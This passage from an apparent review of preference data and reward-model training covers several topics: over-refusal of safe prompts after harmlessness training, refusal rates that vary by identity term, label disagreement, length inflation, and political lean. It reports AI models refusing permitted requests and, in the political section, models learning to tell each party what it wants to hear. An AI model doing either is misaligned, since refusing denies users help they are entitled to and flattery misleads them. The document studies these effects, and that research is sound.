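| OPT 2.7B | Both parts | 26.0% | 62.5% |

Adding the harmless part made all three models refuse far more unsafe requests, but they also began to refuse between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Many of these refusals expressed confusion rather than a principled objection. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 Large's outputs, up from 0.1%, often in statements that the model didn't understand the question. Because the phrase search counts both confusion and caution as refusal, the figures for both safe and unsafe prompts probably overstate deliberate refusal.

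GPT-2 Large also allows a rough comparison between scores and outputs. As a mixed reward model in the experiments of Tanwar and Atanasova, it scored a refusal higher on 88% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 40% of the safe ones. As a DPO-trained language model, it refused 61% of the unsafe prompts and 34% of the safe ones. The methods and the exact prompts differ, but both models favored refusal too often on safe prompts and not often enough on unsafe ones.

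### Refusals that depend on who is mentioned

Over-refusal was more common for some identity groups than for others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" occur more often in the harmless part of HH-RLHF, and words such as "old" and "young" more often in the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues substituted 50 identity terms into each of the 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 Large, trained on both parts, refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

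The model learned to tell helpfulness prompts from harmlessness prompts partly by their identity terms, though no annotator asked for this and such terms don't make a request harmful. The shortcut causes few errors on HH-RLHF's own prompts, because identity terms there do predict which instruction applied.

To check this explanation, Chehbouni and colleagues retrained the models without any conversation whose prompt contained one of the terms. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 Large and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell for all three, by between 3 and 12 points. So filtering weakened refusal in general, and only part of the improvement on safe prompts can come from breaking the association with identity.

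Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the field has drawn the wrong lesson from results like these. About half of the 100 influential papers they surveyed mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and these papers tend to treat it as a consequence of making a model safe, whatever the training data. Some conflict is real, since no answer can both explain how to kill someone and refuse to. But a model that refuses a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group is neither helpful nor harmless, and better labels could fix that without giving up either value.

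### Labels that reward models contradict

A reward model doesn't reproduce every label it is trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters, failed to do so. One was trained on three datasets about the quality of answers and summaries, and the other on the same three plus HH-RLHF, so comparing them shows the effect of adding HH-RLHF to the pool.

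Training on HH-RLHF reversed the model's preference for harmful texts over harmless ones. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark which of 19 features each text showed, then estimated how much each feature adds to the score when the others stay the same. By this estimate, harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before the training and 2.09 points higher afterwards.

The model's agreement with HH-RLHF's labels rose from 57% to 74%. On the other 26% of pairs, the later model preferred the reply that the annotator rejected, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. On 8% of all pairs, the earlier model had agreed with the annotator but the later one did not.

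| Agreement with the human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after adding HH-RLHF | 48% | 86% |
| Only after | 26% | 74% |
| Only before | 8% | 47% |
| Neither | 18% | 34% |

"Resistance" is probably too strong a word for this. Slocum and colleagues put disagreement between raters on HH-RLHF at 37%. If the split were the same on every pair, about 75.5% of raters would be on the majority side, since 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. A reward model that always picked the majority's choice would then contradict 24.5% of individual labels, or more if some pairs are more contested than others. The observed 26% is therefore about what a very good model would produce from labels this noisy.

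The last column of the table supports that reading, since GPT-4 Turbo usually contradicts the human label where the reward model persistently does. Many of these pairs are hard to rank, and GPT-4 Turbo had no preference on 73% of the dataset. Disagreement was also more likely when the rejected reply seemed good or the preferred one seemed bad, which fits the audit's finding that annotators often chose between two poor replies.

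Some of the disagreement between GPT-4 Turbo and the human labels may arise because GPT-4 Turbo scored every text for both helpfulness and harmlessness, while each human label followed an instruction to consider only one. An annotator who correctly picked the less harmful reply could therefore appear mistaken if the other reply was more helpful.

Some of the errors come from the reward model rather than the annotators, and its score evidently depends partly on how positive a reply sounds. Revel and colleagues had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the labels fell by three points, and it was more likely to switch to the wrong reply when the rewriting made the rejected reply sound more positive or the preferred one less positive.

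### Arena's votes against refusing

A pooled dataset can combine HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels with conflicting votes like those from Arena, where a refusal lowers a response's win rate by 31 points. To test the effect of those votes, Movva and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B into a reward model on Arena data alone. It scored 8.9% on the safety section of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. The helpful-only HH-RLHF models scored 11.1% on the same section, and the mixed models scored 33.4%.

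The researchers then used their refusal feature to find the pairs in which one response most clearly refused and the other complied, and swapped their preferred and rejected labels. After 1,000 swaps, safety accuracy was 46.2%. Accuracy on the other sections, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

The thousand swapped labels are a small share of the training set. The two Arena releases behind it held roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering. The refusal feature is active in about 16% of pairs, and refusals win roughly 34.5% of those. If 100,000 comparisons remained after filtering, the swaps would raise that win rate to at most 41%, so refusals would still lose most of these pairs. Safety accuracy can still rise because the swaps target toxic requests, which the reward model can learn to treat separately.

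The experiment measured maths and instruction following, but not whether the new reward model also prefers refusing harmless requests. That side effect appeared when Chehbouni's team added the harmless part of HH-RLHF.

### Mistakes or preferences?

Movva and colleagues call the votes they reversed misaligned and the procedure data curation, which suggests that the voters got something wrong. If the voters had merely been careless, though, their errors would have gone in both directions and the reward model would have scored around 25% on safety. Its actual score of 8.9% means that the votes consistently favoured the unsafe response.

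Arena's voters also penalise responses by 14 points for avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions. This effect did not change when Movva and colleagues excluded every pair containing an explicit refusal, so it isn't just annoyance at being refused. Many of these voters seem to have wanted the content and voted for the model that supplied it.

The labels are therefore accurate records of what the voters preferred, but a developer doesn't have to follow them. The people who might be hurt by a harmful answer don't vote on Arena, and a voter who enjoys seeing a chatbot break its rules on a test site may not want the same behaviour from a product their children use. These are good reasons to overrule such votes, but a developer who does so is choosing a policy, and the benchmark that shows an improvement has a similar policy built into its answers.

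Overruling voters also changes how chatbots rank. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's leaderboard with the swapped labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

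## Length and formatting

Annotators also disagree about how long an answer should be. The voting theory predicts that training can favour a medium length that nobody strongly wants. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of annotator who compare summaries of the same text.

| Summary | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Reward for type C | Average reward | Borda score |
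|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.502 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

The Borda scores assume that each type follows a Bradley–Terry model with κ = 1 and that the three lengths are equally common among the candidates. Types A and C each pick the medium summary over the short one 73% of the time, and type B does 5% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. The medium summary beats the long one by the same margin, while short and long tie. DPO therefore ranks the medium summary first, even though it has the lowest average reward.

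The best-fitting scores put the medium summary only 0.013 ahead. If β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to write each length, the trained model writes a medium summary 36% of the time and each of the others 32% of the time. A model trained on the average rewards would write a medium summary 2% of the time. If type A grew from 33.3% to 33.9% of annotators and the other two types shrank equally, the long summary would come first. The medium summary also loses its lead if κ falls to 0.96. The lead grows when annotators are more consistent. If everyone always picks the summary they value more, the medium summary gets two thirds of the votes against each of the others, and the trained model writes it 99.8% of the time.

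The prediction also requires a reward model that can score each length separately. A reward that is linear in length cannot rank a middle length above both extremes. With these annotators, the best-fitting slope is zero, and a small surplus of type A or type B would make the reward favour one extreme.

### Longer answers, not medium ones

In experiments without a length correction, models have mostly drifted towards longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from this drift. Its experiments used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated preferences).

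| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when length is the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues got the fourth row by sorting answers into bins of similar length and measuring how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT it hardly rose. This estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but in a run with a stronger KL penalty, the share of the reward gain not due to length was still only 15%.

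For the last row, Singhal and colleagues discarded the learned reward and rewarded answers only for being close to a longer target length. This did about as well as ordinary RLHF. The judges were AI models that imitated human annotators and may have favoured length themselves, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced answers that averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Answers from the model trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

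DPO has the same problem. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, where preferred replies average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model's replies were about twice as long as either. Smaller values of β, which weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting model, produced longer replies, as expected if a weaker penalty lets the model move further in the direction the labels favour.

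Newer models show the effect too. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a recent open reward model and prompts from Arena. Its answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat quality, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. On another test, AlpacaEval, the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, but its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Length kept rising throughout training and showed no sign of settling at a compromise.

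### Why the drift goes so far

A shared taste for longer answers helps explain the direction of the length bias. In the summary example, preferences for long and short texts cancel out, but the real groups of annotators in MultiPref all favoured verbosity. Findeis and colleagues also found that Arena's voters disfavoured concise answers (a strength of −0.09). When most groups lean the same way, a vote is unlikely to produce a compromise.

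The preference for longer responses in the data is often too weak to explain how much longer a model's responses become after training. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that preferred texts in HH-RLHF are on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones. Something in training must amplify this small difference for response length to double.

Part of the explanation is that a small β amplifies preferences. In WebGPT, the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. If length alone explained this and β were 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the longer answer in a typical pair by about ten.

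The rest seems to come from optimisation pushing the model beyond the data. Park and colleagues found that length had little or no correlation with DPO's implicit reward on the answers in the training data, but explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on the trained model's own answers. Annotators had seen few answers that long, so their labels contained little information about where extra length stops helping.

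Singhal and colleagues found a related weakness in explicit reward models. On most training pairs, the models scored the two answers almost equally. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, even where the model was wrong. A reward model may therefore learn from a few easy pairs that longer is better, then apply that rule everywhere.

Longer answers can also be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated a preference for length from a preference for completeness by giving AI judges some answers with added padding and others with content cut off. It reports that all five judges could recognise the more complete answer when content was missing. Three also favoured padding, while Claude slightly disfavoured it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that attributes the higher win rates of longer answers mainly to the extra information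 they contain.

But quality can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-8B with a length correction and got a higher score, 92.8, from answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Almost none of the extra length in the uncorrected run was needed. Taste and quality plausibly start the drift toward longer answers, and amplification and extrapolation then make them much longer than annotators asked for.

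### The minority that prefers paragraphs

Formatting shows individual disagreement more clearly. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate by 48 points at equal length. A list therefore beats paragraphs about 74% of the time. Yet they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

That estimate comes from their regression with a personal weight bᵢ for each annotator i:

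P(annotator i prefers A) = σ( a + bᵢ·z + c·ℓ )

Here z measures how much more response A relies on paragraphs than response B does, and ℓ is the difference in length. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each annotator, then combined the results, allowing for some of the variation between annotators being noise from limited data. The resulting bell curve of weights has a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The 18% is the area under the curve above zero, so it depends on the curve's assumed shape and isn't a direct count of annotators.

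The spread is nearly twice that of any other feature in the dataset. Weights on paragraphs also vary significantly with age, education and gender.

A single reward cannot represent bᵢ, so it fits the pooled 74–26 split with a gap of about 1.05 in favour of lists. If β is 0.1 and the reference model uses both formats equally often, the ideal trained model writes paragraphs about once in 35,000 answers. The 18% who prefer paragraphs almost never get them, and neither does anyone else when they would have chosen paragraphs.

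Still, this minority differs from the students who badly needed information about grants. On the fitted bell curve, annotators who favour paragraphs have an average weight of about 0.23, while the rest average −0.51. If consistent choices indicate strong preferences, the majority cares more and lists probably have the higher average utility as well, so the loss comes from giving everyone the same format.

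Formatting is also relatively safe to personalise, since it carries none of the political risks of tailoring a model's opinions. Movva and colleagues let only the weight on formatting vary between annotators and learned it from 16 conversations per annotator. This improved the accuracy of their preference predictions (measured by AUC) by up to 1.1%, which is a small gain but came from adjusting a single feature. Users can also ask for paragraphs, although many won't know they need to.

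### Corrections during training

The simplest way to control length is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. Park and colleagues worked out what this means for DPO. If |y| is the number of tokens in a response and α is the penalty per token, the loss becomes

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] + α( |y⁺| − |y⁻| ) )

The new term attributes part of each preference to length, so the model doesn't have to learn that part. For example, suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer. The new term equals 1, so the predicted preference starts at 73% and the pair has less influence on training. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the prediction starts at 27% and the pair has more influence.

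On HH-RLHF, this kept replies much closer to their original length. At matched lengths, the corrected models' win rates were close to 20% higher than those of ordinary DPO models, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO calculates the likelihood of long answers, and reports output 10–40% shorter with better performance.

A fixed length penalty works against everyone who chose a longer answer, whether they liked padding or needed the detail. In the summary example, a penalty that lowers the medium summary's score by just over 0.013 more than the short one's would put the short summary first. Type B would get its favourite, although type A is equally numerous and feels equally strongly. Treating the penalty as a neutral correction assumes that the taste for length is a mistake.

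Li and colleagues prefer to scale the reward. They first convert it to a number between 0 and 1, then divide by 1 + 0.33 × (the answer's length / the average length of the model's current answers to the same prompt). An answer twice the average length therefore needs about 25% more reward before the correction than one of average length to get the same final score. Because the correction multiplies the reward, a bad answer gains little from being short. A subtracted penalty lacks this safeguard, and in their experiments it quickly shortened answers and made them much worse. Because length is measured against other answers to the same prompt, hard questions can still get long replies, though the correction still works against users who want more detail than the model usually gives.

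Another option is to change the data, as Singhal and colleagues did by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. This in effect discards some votes for longer answers. It worked very well on Stack, where the model's answers fell to 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and beat those of the uncorrected model 57% of the time. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the reward still correlated with length at 0.62, so equalising the votes didn't remove the bias.

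### Corrections to scores and rankings

Developers can also adjust the scores of a trained reward model by estimating how much of each score is predicted by the answer's length and subtracting that amount. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which summarises earlier results, this raised the average score of 33 reward models on the benchmark RewardBench by 3.11 points. The adjustment removes the average preference for longer answers, but also some of the credit for information that only a longer answer could contain.

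Length-controlled evaluation applies a similar idea to comparisons between chatbots. A regression predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, and the evaluator calculates each chatbot's win rate with the length term removed. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is an AI model, this raised the correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also favor long answers, but it's likely that the AI judge favored them even more and that the correction mostly overrides the judge's preference. The improvement therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to length.

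Shorter answers alone don't show that a length correction has worked. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with and without a penalty per token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop. Lamparth and colleagues think a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly anyway.

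They also retested the score adjustment on five reward models. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also found overcorrection in a reward model whose developers had trained it to have no length bias.

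Overcorrecting for length is most likely to hurt people who have a good reason to want a long answer. When a user asks for a detailed explanation, for example, a correction that treats length as a bias on every prompt will penalise the model for doing what the user asked.

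## Political content

PRISM and Community Alignment are among the few preference datasets designed to collect political disagreement, so they show most clearly what people reward when a chatbot discusses a contested subject.

### Who labelled the contested conversations

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through a crowdwork site in late 2023. The British and American groups roughly match the census in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something that would divide people in their community or country. The last instruction led to conversations about abortion, gender identity and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

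Up to four chatbots answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They told the chatbots to stay within 50 words, which leaves little room to describe several positions.

PRISM records participants' religion but not their political affiliation, so researchers can't split its labels by party. Participants also chose their own topics, so the labels on a topic come from the people who raised it. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region did.

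Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to build the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Annotators responded to some fixed prompts and wrote others themselves, under the same "values-guided" instruction as in PRISM. For the first message, a model wrote its ordinary answer and three others meant to represent diverse values. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset directly shows how people disagree about the same answers. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, but some of its prompts are nearly identical. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences still differed within such groups of prompts.

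### What a preference for balance rewards

PRISM's annotators prefer responses that engage with political questions without being partisan. Movva and colleagues found that, at equal length, a neutral tone that avoids partisan language raises a response's win rate by 9 points. Asserting definite opinions lowers it by 8, and declining to express any view on a controversial topic lowers it by 14. Answering a question about abortion with substantive information raises it by 11. In the slider ratings, phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" also lowered an answer's rating, though less than outright refusals did. Arena's voters dislike evasion too. Findeis and colleagues measured a strength of −0.07 for an avoidant tone.

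Training on these labels should therefore favour an answer that explains the main positions without choosing between them. With a 14-point penalty, a response that declines to give a view wins about 43% of the time. If β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to decline or engage, an ideally trained model declines about 6% of the time.

But the labels don't determine which positions belong in a balanced answer or how much space each should get. An answer about carbon taxes can have a neutral tone whether it treats global warming as an established fact or as one side's opinion.

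The 8-point penalty for definite opinions, which means that such a response wins about 46% of the time, is also an average over people with different politics. Everyone could mildly dislike chatbots with opinions. The same average could also arise if people who share the opinion choose the response 65% of the time and an equal number who reject it choose it 27% of the time. In the second case, annotators want agreement, and the pooled data favor a neutral answer only because their opposing preferences offset each other.

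### A disliked topic is not a rejected value

Raters' preferences between responses on a topic can also easily be mistaken for their views on the topic itself. Community Alignment's 34-point penalty for sustainability seems to reflect dislike of irrelevant advice rather than opposition to the cause, and PRISM's preference for substantive answers about abortion doesn't show support for abortion.

Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could also apply the penalty to prompts where sustainability is relevant. A response with a 34-point penalty wins about 33% of the time. If a reward model applied that penalty to every prompt, a language model that had mentioned sustainability in half its answers would, after training with β = 0.1, mention it in about one in 1,200. Someone who asked how to reduce the environmental impact of a renovation would get poor advice, although no annotator had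 objected to discussing sustainability in response to such a question.

Developers can check for this by testing the reward model on prompts that ask about the topic. If the penalty disappears there, the model has learned that annotators dislike irrelevant advice. If it persists, the model has generalized that dislike into a penalty on the advice even when it is relevant, which works like a political position.

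### Do reward models lean left?

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. They scored the statements with three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the largest model had the largest gap.

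To test whether subjective labels were responsible, Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models solely to prefer true statements over false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, and four datasets: science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and simple facts written by other models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the trained model scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

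The researchers considered two explanations for the political lean. One was that political material had slipped into the truthfulness data. They found it in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and removed it before training. The other was writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negatives, for example, a reward model could learn to penalise negatives. A simple model that used only short word sequences showed a similar political pattern on the machine-written facts but not on the other three datasets, so style explains little of the lean.

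The remaining explanations for the lean are what the models learned in pretraining and perhaps the statements themselves. On some topics the left-leaning statement may be closer to the scientific consensus, in which case a model trained on truth should prefer it. The ordinary reward models favoured left-leaning statements most strongly on climate change and animal rights, and slightly favoured right-leaning ones on taxation.

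Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models. For each of 493 survey questions, she converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Fulay and colleagues had found that one of the seven models leaned left, but in Elle's test the models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and poorly matched people with more extreme ideologies.

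Fulay and colleagues tested which of two statements a reward model scores higher, while Elle tested whether the spread of a model's scores resembles the spread of a group's answers. Her result shows that "left-leaning" is a poor guide to whose survey answers these models resemble. It doesn't show that the models are conservative, because a model that scores all the options almost equally would match any group whose members disagree a lot, whatever their politics.

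Most newer tests examine finished chatbots rather than reward models. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) placed every model it tested on the economic left and the socially libertarian side of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies and reports that most leading models lean left, mildly to strongly and especially on polarised topics, but take right-leaning positions on some issues. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found no clearly right-leaning model, but most of the instruction-tuned models it tested showed different amounts of bias on two questionnaires, so the direction of the lean is better established than its size. All these tests predate the leading models of late 2026.

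Studies disagree about whether models lean left before instruction tuning. *Only a Little to the Left* found that base models were close to neutral and that instruction tuning moved all three open model families left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) instead asked models for policy recommendations and found that base models already leaned left, though usually less than chatbots. Instruction tuning usually also trains models to imitate example answers, so a shift at that stage can't be attributed to preference labels alone.

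### Training the same model on different groups

A more direct test is to train copies of one model on labels from different groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers to gender-related prompts. They used DPO to train copies of seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each copy on the same number of ratings from a single group.

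Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on white rather than Black participants' ratings made a similar difference, and training on women's rather than men's ratings lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs. These are differences in tone, and the study didn't measure whether the models took different political positions. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot, so the models trained on liberals' ratings don't represent a shared liberal view.

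In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turned American survey questions into chat prompts and wrote replies arguing for each option. In every training pair, the preferred reply argued for the option that a group chose most often. The Democratic and Republican datasets each had 28,170 pairs based on the same 939 questions, and the researchers trained four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

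On 265 new questions, DPO made the models match both parties' most common answers more often. But the models matched Democrats better before training and gained more from the Democratic labels, so the gap roughly doubled for all four models. An equal number of labels from each party therefore doesn't guarantee an equal effect. The cause could be the models' starting point, or Republican answers may be harder to predict from one question to the next.

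As a side effect, the training also changed how readily the models validated users and gave in to their mistaken beliefs, even on prompts that contained no clue to anyone's politics. These changes differed from group to group.

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) varied the mixture by simulating two audiences, one 90% Democratic and 10% Republican and the other the reverse. For each of 500 survey questions, a model generated eight answers, each choosing one of the survey's options. A simulated Democrat preferred an answer whose option had the most support among real Democrats and rejected one whose option had the least. Simulated Republicans followed the same rule for their party. They then trained two copies of the model with DPO at β = 0.1 and compared them on 160 new questions that divide the parties.

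| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In all five runs with each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. The effect could extend to new subjects. When Törnberg and colleagues removed a whole policy area from training, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on 34–40% of its questions, depending on the prompt format. Transfer was weaker and less consistent for the other two models.

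The test was deliberately strong because its labels contained no disagreement within a party. If 60% of Democrats choose one option and 40% choose another, every simulated Democrat prefers the first. Disagreement between the copies also depended heavily on the amount of training. With a lower learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the Qwen copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%.

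### What a mixed model learns

Törnberg and colleagues also replaced part of each audience with simulated users drawn from the whole survey population. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with one run per mixture.

| Share of labels from the whole population | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

In the last row, the two copies learned from random samples of the same population, so 3.8% is a rough estimate of how much they differ by chance. The figures in the rows above are larger, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the divergence, at least in this model. The main experiment had no such comparison.

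Pooling made the copies agree more, but their agreement doesn't show which position they share. Both could give the majority's answer, which is more likely than neutrality because the labelling rule favours popular options. The survey mixtures that Liu and colleagues tested also support this, because their models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the data would justify.

A neutral answer can win only if annotators see it. Suppose a contested question has a progressive, a balanced and a conservative answer, all equally common among the candidates. Progressives and conservatives each rank their own side's answer first, the balanced one second and the opposing one last. People in the middle rank the balanced answer first and split evenly on which of the other two comes second. The table shows what an ideal model would write at β = 0.1 if the reference model were equally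 likely to write each available answer.

| Annotators | Candidates | Progressive | Balanced | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% progressive, 45% conservative | All three | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 45% progressive, 20% middle, 35% conservative | All three | 6% | 93% | under 1% |
| 45% progressive, 20% middle, 35% conservative | No balanced answer | 88% | – | 12% |

When people split into two camps with nobody in the middle, the model mostly adopts the majority's position. A middle group of 20% is enough to make it almost always neutral. But if the developer never offers those same people a balanced answer, the model becomes partisan. This could explain why PRISM's labels favour balance while models trained on survey options take sides. Survey questions may have a middle option, but they rarely include an answer that explains both views.

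A model trained on mixed preferences can also learn to agree with whoever is asking. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on an even mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with the user's party stated in each prompt. Changing the stated party changed Mistral's answer on 19–24% of new questions, but Qwen's on only 3–4%. They did only one run per model, so the difference between them may not be reliable. For Mistral, though, stating the otherwise hidden party seems to have led the model to tell each party what it wants to hear instead of combining both parties' preferences.

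Pooling preferences can disadvantage small groups even when nobody takes a partisan position. *MixDPO* (2026) examined a small Llama model trained with ordinary DPO on PRISM and on Community Alignment. When an education group had few annotators, the model tended to favour that group's preferred responses by smaller margins than average. An overall score hides this difference because these groups contribute few of the comparisons.

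How developers combine ratings also matters. When Ali and colleagues trained on every individual rating, toxicity fell by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 when they kept only the majority rating for each answer. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging worked almost as well (0.229), and it also reduces the ratings to one number per answer. The advantage over majority ratings may therefore come from preserving the strength of people's judgments rather than from keeping minority opinions separate.

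### Annotators, candidates, backbones and rules

The matched experiments show that annotators' politics can change a model, but not that those politics caused the left lean usually found in models. In the truthfulness experiment, a lean appeared without political labels, which is evidence against that explanation. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) also found no significant correlation between models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases and the leanings of their post-training data.

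Who the annotators are could matter more when developers learn from their own users. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. A company that trains on its users' votes may therefore start with a politically skewed sample. Kirk and colleagues found a related effect when they let samples of PRISM participants choose one chatbot for everyone. When only white Americans chose, the average American was at least as satisfied as when a representative group chose, but non-white Americans were worse off.

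Zhang and colleagues provide better experimental evidence that the candidate responses matter. They kept PRISM's prompts and changed only the responses. A GPT-4o judge labelled every set of responses according to one value, such as respect for tradition, so the labels contained no disagreement. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 chatbots, beat their starting versions at expressing the chosen value only about as often as expected by chance. When the responses instead came from one model that had written them to represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models won around 70–90% of the comparisons.

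The judge rarely had a real choice among the original answers. Across the models tested, only 15% of sets of four ordinary answers to everyday prompts included a traditional one, compared with 60% when the prompt asked for diverse values.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people and estimated that the range of values in chatbots' English answers covers only 41% of individual preferences. The estimate excludes all cases where someone chose an ordinary Llama answer over three answers written to express particular values, which Americans did 61% of the time. They may have liked the Llama answer's quality rather than its values, but the estimate probably exaggerates how dissatisfied people are with what chatbots offer.

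The backbone affects both the values a model starts with and how far labels shift them. The same labelling procedure changed Qwen far more than Mistral, and reward models can inherit values from pretraining even when their preference data are identical. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified 3.84% of sampled documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining data as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. An imbalance like this could make a model lean left before any annotator is involved, but document counts can't show that it did. Of the explanations tested here, pretraining best fits the lean in the truthfulness models, but nobody has confirmed it by changing the pretraining data and repeating the experiment.

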